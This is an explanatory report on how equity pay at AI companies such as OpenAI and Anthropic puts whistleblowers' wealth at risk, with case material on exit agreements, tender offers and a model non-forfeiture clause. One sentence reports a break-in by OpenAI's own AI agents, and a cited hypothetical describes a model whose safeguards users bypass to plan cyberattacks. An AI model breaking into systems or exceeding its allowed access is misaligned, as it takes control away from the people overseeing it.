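# Protecting whistleblowers' equity and paying bounties to AI company employees who report risks

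## How AI company shares are earned and sold, and why that matters to whistleblowers

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing or danger within the organisation, to an authority or to the public. At frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, people with such knowledge tend to hold much of their wealth in equity, an ownership or profit-sharing stake received as pay. Their employer writes most of the rules for earning the stake, keeping it and turning it into money. An engineer who reports a danger can therefore lose much of this wealth as well as a salary.

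There are two broad remedies. A law, contract or company policy can protect whistleblowers' equity so that they don't lose it by reporting. Or someone, usually a government, can pay a bounty for useful information. Designing either remedy requires some knowledge of how equity pay works, because the employer can affect it at several points, and a remedy that covers one may miss the others.

### Grants, vesting and the main instruments

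Equity pay starts with a grant, a promise of a stated number of shares or rights to shares. The employee earns this equity by staying at the company, a process called vesting. Equity not yet earned is "unvested". Walker, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, treats four years with a one-year "cliff" as the standard schedule. Nothing vests during the first year, a quarter of the grant then vests at once, and the rest usually vests monthly. Competition for researchers has loosened this schedule at the top of the market. OpenAI has scrapped its waiting period, which Quartz reported was six months by then.

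*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting legislation, names three equity instruments that frontier companies use. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee one share once they meet certain conditions, normally a period of service. Private companies often also require a stock-market listing or a sale of the company. Otherwise, employees would owe tax when they received their shares but couldn't sell them to pay it.

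A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price, called the exercise price, that the company fixes when it grants the option. Its value comes from the gap between that price and the current one, which can be large. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, its outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.91, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The holder must still pay the exercise price plus any tax, and many option plans give departing employees only about three months to do so. Profit participation units, which OpenAI formerly issued, gave staff a claim on future profits without making them ordinary shareholders.

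### Why private shares are hard to sell

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they don't trade on an exchange. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's Class A common stock still had no public market in October 2026. US securities law also limits the resale of unregistered shares, and companies commonly require holders to get the board's consent to sell or to offer the shares to the company first.

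Holders of private-company shares usually sell them through a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell to the company or to chosen investors at a set price. Tender offers were once occasional but are now a routine part of private-company finance, Hamza Shad (2026) wrote in the *Data Minute*, a newsletter from the equity-management firm Carta. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a deal to let "some employees" sell. That wording leaves the employer to decide which employees may sell. Anthropic's chief executive and president, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sold shares at $25.91 each in an April 2026 tender offer, according to 张's Chinese-language report, *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权，IPO后持股价值或高达2000亿美元*.

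A stock-market listing gradually reduces the employer's control over employees' shares. Shareholders usually sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period after the listing. Fore's *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026) reported that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell 10% of their stock as soon as trading began, and may sell a further 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. Former employees and consultants were also eligible on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the remaining shares are released in stages over the following year. After that, former employees can sell through a stockbroker without relying on the company's goodwill. OpenAI's staff cannot yet do this because their company is still private and has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue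 soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

### One employee, from grant to sale

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, joins a private AI company on a salary of $250,000. She also receives 4,800 RSUs that vest over four years. At the share price of $250 when she joins, they are worth $1.2 million, or $300,000 a year, so equity makes up about 55% of her pay. For simplicity, this example assumes that her RSUs vest based only on her length of service.

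| Month | What happens to Ruth's equity | What the employer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She receives a grant of 4,800 units | The size of the grant, the vesting schedule, and the terms on forfeiture and resale |
| 1–11 | Nothing vests | Whether to keep her; if it dismisses her now, she leaves with no shares |
| 12 | 1,200 units vest | Whether to give her a further grant |
| 13–29 | 100 units vest each month, and the share price climbs to $1,000 | Whether to keep her, month by month |
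| 30 | She has 3,000 vested shares and sells 600 in a tender offer for $600,000 | Whether and when to hold the offer, on what terms, who may take part, and how much each person may sell |
| 36 | She holds 3,000 vested shares ($3 million) and 1,200 unvested units ($1.2 million) | Whether to invite her to the next offer, and whether to use any forfeiture term in her contract |

In month 36, Ruth concludes that a model her company is about to release is dangerous, and she reports it to a government agency. The company fires her. What she could lose depends on which of its powers the company uses.

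### Three kinds of loss

*Loss of unvested equity.* Ruth loses her 1,200 unvested units, worth $1.2 million, on the day she leaves. Vesting stops for anyone who leaves, so the company needs no special clause and need not mention her report. This makes the money hard to recover, because she has to prove why the company dismissed her. The sums at real companies are large. Anthropic had about 1.03 billion RSUs outstanding at its listing, and EconoTimes found in the final prospectus that none of them had yet met its service condition. At $83 each, they are worth about $85 billion, more than a third of the value of all the company's outstanding options and units. 张 reported that even the Amodeis' 2026 awards vest quarterly after the listing only while the two remain employed.

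When an engineer leaves for a competitor, the new employer may cover this loss. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers to researchers at rival laboratories included compensation for the equity they would forfeit. Someone who has just reported their employer to the authorities can hardly count on a similar offer.

*Cancelling vested equity* means taking back the $3 million Ruth has already earned. To do this, the company needs a contract term that allows it, or at least one vague enough to support a threat. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements made this danger widely known. The company pressed departing staff to promise not to criticise it, under threat of losing their vested equity. By Gantt's account, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $1.7 million.

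*Being unable to sell.* The company may let Ruth keep her 3,000 shares but not invite her to the next tender offer. She is then a millionaire on paper with no salary and perhaps a lawyer to pay. This harm is harder to price than the others, and sometimes there is no financial loss. A holder shut out of Anthropic's offer at $25.91 in April 2026 would have owned shares priced at $83 seven months later. But nobody knew that in April, and the excluded holder bears the whole risk of a fall while colleagues can reduce theirs by selling some shares. MarketWatch reported that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and ended the same week at $88.30.

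Each kind of loss needs a different remedy. Better contract terms can stop a company from cancelling equity, but they don't help an employee whose unvested units lapse on dismissal. A court award for those units, in turn, doesn't get a former employee into a share sale.

### How much of AI pay is equity

The most direct estimate, from Ganz and Koch, covers only Anthropic. They put median total pay for its engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, from equity. The data come from engineers who chose to report their pay, so the figures may be too high or too low for the rest.

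The only split between salary and equity that comes from a securities filing is for executives. According to 张, each of the Amodeis received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, plus stock and options that the filing valued at about $13 million, so equity was around 95% of their pay. An ordinary engineer's share is surely lower, but the figure suggests that the proportion rises with seniority.

Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of about 4,000. The number comes from financial data that investors had seen, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. It is a mean, which a few huge awards can pull well above what a typical employee gets, and it was reported without a matching figure for cash pay. The Decoder's figure of 46.2% is stock pay as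 a share of OpenAI's revenue, not of employees' total pay. The cost has kept growing, reaching $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Journal attributed that figure to people familiar with the matter, and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) repeats it.

Anthropic's updated prospectus reported $1.7 billion in employee compensation for the same quarter. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated that this was $106,920 per employee per month. That is close to $1.3 million a year, more than double the median in the self-reported data. However, this compares a mean over the whole staff with a median among engineers who volunteered their pay, and the total doesn't show how much of the compensation was equity.

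All of these figures describe a year's pay, but a whistleblower also has shares accumulated in earlier years at stake, and at a successful company those shares multiply in value. At the listing price, Anthropic's outstanding options and RSUs were worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. EconoTimes, which did the calculation, warned that the average doesn't describe any particular employee. The prospectus has no breakdown by person, and the total ignores tax, about $5.2 billion in exercise costs, and shares that staff already own outright. Early employees hold far more than the average, and at least 400 of them had stakes of $100 million or more, according to a CNBC count that Fore cites. Those who joined in 2023 could sell up to $25 million of stock on the first day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar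 IPO*. People with this much stock can afford to lose a job, but the shares they have not yet sold are still at risk.

### Why reporting a danger differs from reporting a fraud

Most knowledge about protecting and paying whistleblowers comes from fraud cases. An accountant who reports false invoices can point to a law, a set of books and a sum of money. According to research that Ganz and Koch cite, whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in industries other than AI, compared with 16.5% for internal audits.

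AI hazards fit the pattern badly, as a hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) shows. A company trains a new model that beats its competitors. A routine internal test then reveals that, with a little effort, users can bypass its safeguards and make it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to evade, and publicly misdescribes the test results. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might succeed with charges after a disaster, but that it is at the very least highly uncertain that the company has broken the law. In 2025, an employee fired for warning the government beforehand might have had no legal recourse.

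Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made the same complaint in an open letter the year before, writing that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California has since protected some AI staff who report catastrophic risks, but the underlying problem is that the law changes more slowly than the technology. Bullock and Arnold draw a comparison with the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999. Courts were still settling the legality of its successors in 2005, and AI is moving much faster than file-sharing did.

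The other difference is that often only the people who helped build a model have the information and expertise to recognise its risks, as Bullock and Arnold argue. A regulator who receives a report may struggle to check it, which is why Ganz and Koch want the agencies that take such reports to have technical experts at hand. The report is also usually a forecast, so Ruth may be wrong even if she is careful and well informed. Fraud investigators can look for money that has already moved, but Ruth is warning about something that has not happened yet and won't happen if her warning works.

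### Shielding the whistleblower and paying the whistleblower

Shielding works fairly well despite this uncertainty. A law or contract can protect anyone with a reasonable belief, meaning that a similarly informed person could have believed the report true, even if it proves mistaken. Nobody has to show a crime or estimate the danger in dollars. Shielding also costs companies little. Bullock and Arnold point out that companies comply by not retaliating, which means not harming a person for a report that the law protects.

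Shielding equity cannot leave a whistleblower better off than a colleague who kept quiet. It offers little to a contractor who has no shares. It does not repair a career, and a foreign engineer who keeps every share may still lose the visa that came with the job. It also does not remove the whistleblower's conflict of interest. Even if Ruth's employer behaves perfectly, a correct warning that people take seriously could lower the share price by 10%, which would reduce the value of her vested shares by $300,000.

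A bounty can make up for costs of that kind, and it can reach people who have no equity to protect. But someone has to decide how much a warning is worth, and the money has to come from somewhere. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, pays whistleblowers out of the penalties it collects for breaches of securities law. A dangerous but lawful model release produces no penalty, so a bounty for reporting one would have no obvious source of funding.

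On Bullock and Arnold's figures, the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to some 444 whistleblowers between 2012 and mid-2025, or about $5 million each. That would cover Ruth's entire $4.2 million stake. But it is about a ninth of the value of the average Anthropic employee's options and units at the listing price, so a bounty on that scale could not replace equity protection there. For a contractor with no shares, $5 million might be many years' income.

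## Finding contract terms that can cancel a departing employee's equity

A company can cancel vested equity only if a contract term allows it, so employees can look for such terms in advance. But the terms may be spread across several documents, and employees may not see the worst of these until their last day at work. OpenAI's exit terms, in use until May 2024, are the best-documented case because former staff gave hundreds of pages of them to the news site Vox.

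### How OpenAI's papers fitted together

The first of these terms were in the founding papers of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity, which staff then held as profit participation units. A former employee's vested units would be cancelled unless they signed, within 60 days, a general release, which is a promise not to bring legal claims against the company. A separate clause let OpenAI, at its sole discretion, reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero. The company could also choose who took part in tender offers and, by one outside reader's account, buy units back at any time at fair market value. A buy-back is milder than cancellation, but it still ends a critic's share in future growth, and a private company has no market price to check the offer against.

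OpenAI's contracts with new employees required them to sign a general release when they left or give up their vested units. Such releases are routine, and employees could not tell from this requirement what else OpenAI had put into its version.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for life, even on the basis of public facts. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, meant to list everyone who might have signed, reproduces the main clauses. Employees promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI in a way calculated to harm its reputation. A defamation claim normally fails if the statement is true, but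 the clause as quoted in the post has no exception for true statements.

People who broke the agreement were liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. Signing therefore saved the equity but put the signer's other savings at risk. Employees also promised not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others. The post interpreted this as covering almost anything that might harm the business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, thought it only stopped people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. Anyone considering publishing a critical study would have had to guess which interpretation a court would adopt.

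Signers had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and Piper found that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Current staff therefore couldn't learn from former colleagues what terms they would face when they left. Outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for approval, which matters when that person now advises a government on AI.

The deadline made it hard to get advice. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, according to a later Vox story quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Most people gave in. When one departing employee refused to sign and went to a lawyer, OpenAI threatened instead that it could stop him from selling his units.

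Under these terms, Ruth would have had about a week to choose between her $3 million of vested shares and her freedom to criticise the company. Even if she had signed, the company could have cancelled the shares under the separate clause on dismissed staff, because it had fired her.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. He refused to sign because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He explained this in a forum thread that a user called simeon_c had started to ask whether funders might compensate Kokotajlo.

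Kokotajlo gave no dollar figure in the thread, but he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed to another user that this meant $15 of other wealth for every $85 of equity. Gantt reports that the equity was worth $1.7 million, which would put the family's total wealth at about $2 million and leave about $300,000 without the equity. The percentage and the dollar value are both rough, because Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value the units.

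Published accounts also differ on whether he lost the money. Piper wrote that he had to surrender it, and he too described it as equity he "gave up". But a few weeks later OpenAI promised not to take away vested units, whether or not the holder had signed, and that promise covers him. The $1.7 million is therefore best read as the amount he was prepared to lose.

His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he could not freely reveal what he had learned there because he still owed the company the confidentiality he had promised on joining.

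### What OpenAI withdrew in May 2024, and what it kept

Piper's story appeared on 17 May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it, that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he had not known about the provision but should have.

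Days later, Gizmodo reported that the documents leaked to Vox carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. Altman had signed the holding company's papers in April 2023, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clauses. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month before the story broke. If so, a company can hold this power for years without its leaders planning to use it. They could still decide to use it later, so someone judging a contract doesn't need to settle what Altman knew.

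On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), the company also said it would stop enforcing non-disparagement terms and non-solicitation terms, which typically restrict recruiting former colleagues. It promised to drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers.

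Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this released only "a majority" of past employees, because OpenAI kept mutual agreements, in which the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. In a comment under the *Canaries* post, Piper wrote that these included co-founder Ilya Sutskever's agreement and probably those of the OpenAI leaders who left to start Anthropic. The exception probably covered only a few people, but they were among the best informed.

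In some of the emails that followed, OpenAI said it was "releasing" the recipient from the non-disparagement term. In others it said only that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", an intention it could later change. One recipient doubted that an email had any legal force, since the agreement allowed changes only in a document that both sides had signed. Another asked OpenAI's permission before saying publicly that he had been free to speak since the email arrived, because he still had a duty not to admit that the agreement existed.

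In the memo, OpenAI did not promise to give up its discretion over tender offers or its right to buy back units. Bullock and Arnold point out that the promise also did not change the law, so OpenAI or any competitor could propose similar terms again.

### Why an unused power can still silence people

OpenAI said it never cancelled a vested unit, and nothing in Vox's reporting contradicts that. This is weak evidence that the clause was harmless, because OpenAI would have had no need to cancel units if the threat was enough to make employees comply.

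Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that her company would cancel her $3 million of vested shares if she spoke publicly. Her expected loss is $300,000, more than a year's salary, and the benefit of her warning goes almost entirely to other people. Even if the clause is unenforceable, that helps her only a little. One former OpenAI employee had received legal advice that the whole exit agreement was probably unenforceable, plausibly because a company normally has to give something in return for a new promise, and these employees had already earned their units. But Ruth would have to pay a lawyer to make that argument while the company held her shares. Bullock and Arnold similarly point out that lawsuits can discourage whistleblowers even if they would eventually fail.

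It is hard to say how much silence OpenAI's terms caused. A former employee who had moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote under the *Canaries* post that the financial penalties had never affected their decisions. In this person's experience, criticism was discouraged more by ordinary confidentiality agreements and by the informal power of AI companies, which could withhold research collaboration or make life harder for a critic's friends on the staff. Hilton thought that some signers may never have noticed the clause. However, OpenAI had already released both of them from the terms, and the METR employee had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before. People who felt more constrained were less likely to join a public discussion, so this testimony probably understates the effect of the threat. Still, it gives good reason to expect that removing forfeiture terms will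 do far more to free people to criticise than to disclose information.

### Anthropic's agreements and later practice

Anthropic also asked employees not to disparage it, but offered cash in return. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic began removing these terms from its standard agreements that June and said it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

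Some of these agreements were secret too. The researcher Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed he had signed a "concealed" non-disparagement agreement in return for a cash payment. He had no equity at stake, and later thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely. Anthropic released him when he asked. McCandlish at first said some past agreements were "unclear" about whether signers could mention them, and former staff objected that their agreements had explicitly forbidden it. He then said everyone was free to disclose having signed, but that Anthropic would still honour mutual agreements.

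The public loses the same information under either company's terms, but departing employees risked more by refusing OpenAI's release. They could lose pay they had already earned, whereas someone who turns down severance is no worse off than before the offer.

One case suggests that OpenAI's practice may have changed. In July 2026 the researcher Andrew Ho left the company and, within a day, publicly called frontier AI companies overvalued. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he still described his roughly $700,000 of shares as vested, although he could not sell them until after a stock-market listing. However, doubts about a share price are less threatening to a company than an allegation of danger.

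### When a company has a reason to cancel equity

Employers have a case for keeping some power to cancel equity. An engineer who copied a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and sold them to a competitor could cause losses far larger than any court could collect from one person. The company can take back equity, and the fear of losing it may deter a thief whom a lawsuit would not. Bullock and Arnold accept that AI companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, and warn that an overly broad whistleblower law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors without punishment.

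A useful report about a dangerous model will often contain confidential information. If a company can cancel equity for any "breach of confidentiality" and decides for itself what counts as a breach, it can cancel the equity of most of the people who need protection.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate a breach of confidentiality from an effort to raise safety concerns. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for violating its policies on sensitive information. The researchers said OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. In a letter, the researchers said Balesni had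 removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to guard. She also quotes Charlie Bullock, who knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Chan does not mention the researchers' equity, but a company with a clause like the one OpenAI used to have on dismissed staff could decide such a dispute in its own favour and take the shares the same day.

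A fair exception would therefore cover only the knowing theft or sale of trade secrets, not "misconduct" or breaches of company policy. The company should have to prove the theft or sale in court, and should recover no more than its proven loss. If it fears that the employee will sell the shares before judgment, it can ask the court to freeze them. Going to court is slower and more expensive for employers than cancelling equity themselves. But they could still dismiss or sue someone who shared secrets improperly, and would mainly lose the power to cancel equity before proving their case.

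### A checklist for reading the papers

An employee should ask for every document that the grant letter mentions, including the release employees sign when they leave. Searching these documents for "forfeit", "cancel", "repurchase", "cause" and "discretion" will find most of the terms that can cancel equity. If a company won't show the exit release to a job candidate, the candidate should assume it contains more than a waiver of claims.

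| Clause | Warning sign | Safer term |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "vested" | Units stay unvested until a listing, even after the employee has completed the service | Completed service is enough |
| Forfeiture | The company can cancel earned equity for reasons it judges itself | No forfeiture except for theft proved in court |
| Dismissal for "cause" | Cause includes breach of any policy, and affects vested equity | Dismissal affects only unvested equity |
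| Buy-back | The company can force a sale after departure, at a price it sets | The holder must consent |
| Release on leaving | Keeping vested equity depends on signing | The company offers new money for a release |
| Non-disparagement | The promise has no end date and no exception for true statements | No such promise |
| Secrecy | The signer cannot reveal that the agreement exists | Only the severance amount is confidential |
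| Damages | The signer's liability has no limit | A fixed cap |
| Deadline | The offer expires within days | Several weeks, with paid legal advice |
| Sale and exercise | The company chooses who may sell, or options expire soon after departure | Equal access to sales, and years to exercise |
| Amendment | The company can change the terms alone, or another document overrides them | The holder must agree in writing to any harmful change |

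The row on amendment deserves the closest reading. A company that can rewrite the plan alone can undo every other protection in the table.

### A model non-forfeiture term

A lawyer would need to adapt the following wording to the company's equity plan and the governing law.

1. "Vested Equity" means every share, option or unit for which the Holder has completed the required service, even if another condition, such as a stock-market listing, remains open.
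2. The Company will not cancel, reduce, suspend or buy back Vested Equity without the Holder's written consent, whatever the reason for the Holder's departure. It will not do so because the Holder refuses to sign a document, criticises the Company or reports a concern.
3. If a court finds in a final judgment that the Holder knowingly took or disclosed trade secrets for personal gain or to benefit a competitor, the Company may recover from the Vested Equity the loss that the court has assessed, and no more.
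4. Clause 3 does not apply to a report that the Holder made with reasonable belief to a public authority, within the Company or to a lawyer.
5. Clause 2 does not prevent the Company from withholding tax, the expiry of an option at the end of its stated term, or a sale of the whole Company in which all holders of the same class receive the same terms.
6. This term prevails over every other document, including any release. The Company may not change it without the Holder's written consent, and it binds any successor.

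Clause 4 matters more if governments start paying bounties for reports about AI. Without the clause, a company could argue that a whistleblower who received a bounty had disclosed its secrets for personal gain.

Clause 5 does not protect option holders from a short exercise deadline after they leave. Their vested options can expire even if the company never cancels them, so they need to negotiate a longer exercise period separately.

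A company can extend the protective term to existing and former equity holders by amending its equity plan and the documents of any holding company. That would give holders a contractual right they can enforce, which is more secure than a memo of the company's intentions.

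## Keeping former and dissenting employees in company share sales

A contract term against cancellation would let Ruth keep her vested shares, but she can't pay a lawyer or a mortgage with them. If the company is private, she needs her employer's cooperation to sell the shares, and the employer can refuse without cancelling them.

### How a company can block a sale

The simplest way to keep someone out of a share sale is to not invite them to the tender offer. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed its staff's profit units, let a manager that OpenAI controlled decide which holders could take part, as well as how many units they could sell, when, at what price and to whom. The clause granting this power set no criteria for choosing participants.

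A company can also invite former employees on worse terms. It can give them a lower cap on how much they can sell, hold their sale months later, when the price may have moved, or send those who joined a competitor through a separate process. It can also require all sellers to have complied with company policies and decide for itself who has complied, which threatens dissenters who still work there as well.

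Employees excluded from a company share sale can't get around the exclusion by finding a private buyer. OpenAI (2025) treats any transfer of its equity without its written consent as void and warns that an unauthorised deal may invalidate the equity itself. It counts a pledge as a transfer, so an excluded holder can't borrow against the shares either. Before its listing, Anthropic (2026) likewise refused to recognise any sale that its board had not approved. Delaware law limits such rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), by requiring a shareholder's agreement to any restriction added after they acquired their shares. Departing employees should check that their exit papers don't contain this agreement.

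Former employees may also know too little to judge an offer. Under the 2023 agreement, they lost any right to see OpenAI's books. They could pay an accountant to look once a year, but only to check that they had received the payments due to them.

### OpenAI's rules before June 2024

OpenAI held three rounds of share sales between mid-2021 and March 2024. The last valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). According to internal documents cited in CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars*, current employees could sell up to $10 million each in at least two rounds, while former employees could sell only $2 million and typically sold months later. OpenAI excluded people who had joined competitors from the tender offers and arranged direct sales for them,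 either to itself or to investors it had approved.

In its exit papers, OpenAI also used these sales to press departing employees into signing. It told them that anyone who refused would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Sellers also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". In late May 2024, after the company had promised not to cancel vested units, one former employee asked whether it would ever exclude people from sales, and in what circumstances. He had not received an answer by the time CNBC published its story.

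An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had offered all "eligible" current and former employees the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. But OpenAI decided who was eligible, and even if the price was the same, former employees had a lower cap on how much they could sell. A former employee with $10 million in vested units could sell a fifth of them, while a current employee with the same holding could sell them all.

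### The promise of equal treatment and the sales since

Later that June, OpenAI promised to let former employees working for competitors join its tender offers on the same terms as other former staff, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), a reprint of a CNBC report. It also said it would stop enforcing its right to force former employees to sell at "fair market value", and would revise its documents to match. All sellers would have the same sales limit, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*. But if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, current employees would have priority.

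That exception mattered in the first sale after the promise, in December 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, reported that about 400 people could each sell up to $10 million of shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank, at $210 a share, if they had received the shares more than two years earlier. The eligible stock was worth $2 billion, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion. OpenAI guaranteed current employees the full $10 million and former employees only $2 million, the same figures as under the old rules.

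Suppose former employees had held $800 million of that stock and everyone had wanted to sell. Current employees would have sold all of their $1.2 billion, leaving room for only half of the former employees' shares. If OpenAI had cut every request by the same percentage, everyone would have sold 80% of their shares.

The next sale, in October 2025, was much larger. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI had raised the cap to $30 million per person, and the roughly 75 people who reached it sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain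 uncertain*. A company that buys the shares itself controls who may sell and also has a direct interest in a low price.

These sales are good evidence that OpenAI no longer shuts out former employees as a group. They are much weaker evidence about individuals, because excluding one critic would not noticeably change a total of $7 billion. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left in July 2026 and criticised AI companies' valuations, said he could not sell his shares until after a listing. If the two-year holding rule still applied, it might explain why he could not sell, without any retaliation.

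OpenAI has also relaxed its rules on giving shares to charity. In 2024 it expected to limit donation rounds to current staff, but Field reported in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* that the company later opened them to former employees too.

### What is known about other companies

Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026 that valued the company at $350 billion. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, reported that employees offered fewer shares than buyers wanted because many preferred to keep theirs. Anthropic therefore had no need to ration sales, but it is unclear how it treated former employees.

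Younger AI companies also hold such sales. Decagon, which makes customer-service software, held its first in March 2026, before it was three years old, and more than 300 employees could reportedly take part. Google and Meta employees have little need for such sales because their companies' shares already trade on an exchange.

### Missing one sale with $2 million in shares

Omar, a hypothetical former colleague of Ruth's, owns 2,000 vested shares. The company holds a tender offer at $1,000 a share but doesn't invite him. He could have sold all his shares in it for $2 million. The next sale is a year away.

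Assume that the shares were worth $400 each when he received them, that he paid income tax on that value, and that he will owe 30% tax on any gain since. If he had sold, he would have paid $360,000 in tax and kept $1.64 million. That would have grown to about $1.72 million by the next sale if he had invested it at 5%, ignoring tax on the interest.

| Share price at the next sale | What Omar keeps after tax | Compared with selling a year earlier |
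|---|---|---|
| $600 | $1,080,000 | $642,000 worse |
| $1,000 | $1,640,000 | $82,000 worse |
| $1,500 | $2,340,000 | $618,000 better |

Tax narrows the gap in both directions, because people owe more tax on a larger gain and less on a smaller one. The delay can also change the tax rate. The US federal rate is lower on gains from shares held for more than a year, so someone who received shares recently might save tax by waiting. A seller who has moved to another state may pay more or less state tax.

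The middle row understates the harm to someone who has lost a salary. Omar may need money now for rent and legal fees, and if he can't pledge the shares, he will have to borrow at a higher rate.

Exclusion could cost Omar far more if he held options. Suppose he had 2,000 options with an exercise price of $50 and three months to use them. He would need $100,000 to buy the shares. If the tax authorities treated the other $1.9 million of the shares' value as salary and took 45%, he would owe a further $855,000. Colleagues in the tender offer could pay both amounts from the proceeds. Omar would have to find $955,000 elsewhere or lose the options when they expired, even though nobody had cancelled them.

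### Why a court may struggle to value the loss

If Omar sued, a court would first have to decide whether he would have sold his shares. His former employer could point to Anthropic's April offer, in which many employees kept their shares, and argue that he would have done the same. If the offer was oversubscribed, the court would also have to work out how many shares he could have sold. And if the price had risen by the time of the trial, the company could argue that he was better off for not having sold.

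That last argument relies on hindsight, because Omar bore the risk of a fall for a year. One way to price that risk is to ask what insurance would have cost. A put option is a right to sell at a fixed price, so a one-year put at $1,000 a share would have protected him against any fall. With interest and dividends left out, the standard Black–Scholes formula gives its price as

P = S × [2N(σ√T ÷ 2) − 1]

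where S is the value of the shares, σ the yearly volatility of their price, T the time in years and N the cumulative normal distribution. For $2 million of shares over one year, the formula gives about $240,000 if volatility is 30% and about $470,000 if it is 60%.

A private company has no daily share price to measure volatility from, so each side's expert could defend a different figure. The formula also overstates the loss of someone who would have sold, because the owner of a put still gains if the shares rise. A contract that sets the remedy in advance avoids most of this dispute.

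### Do companies' reasons hold up?

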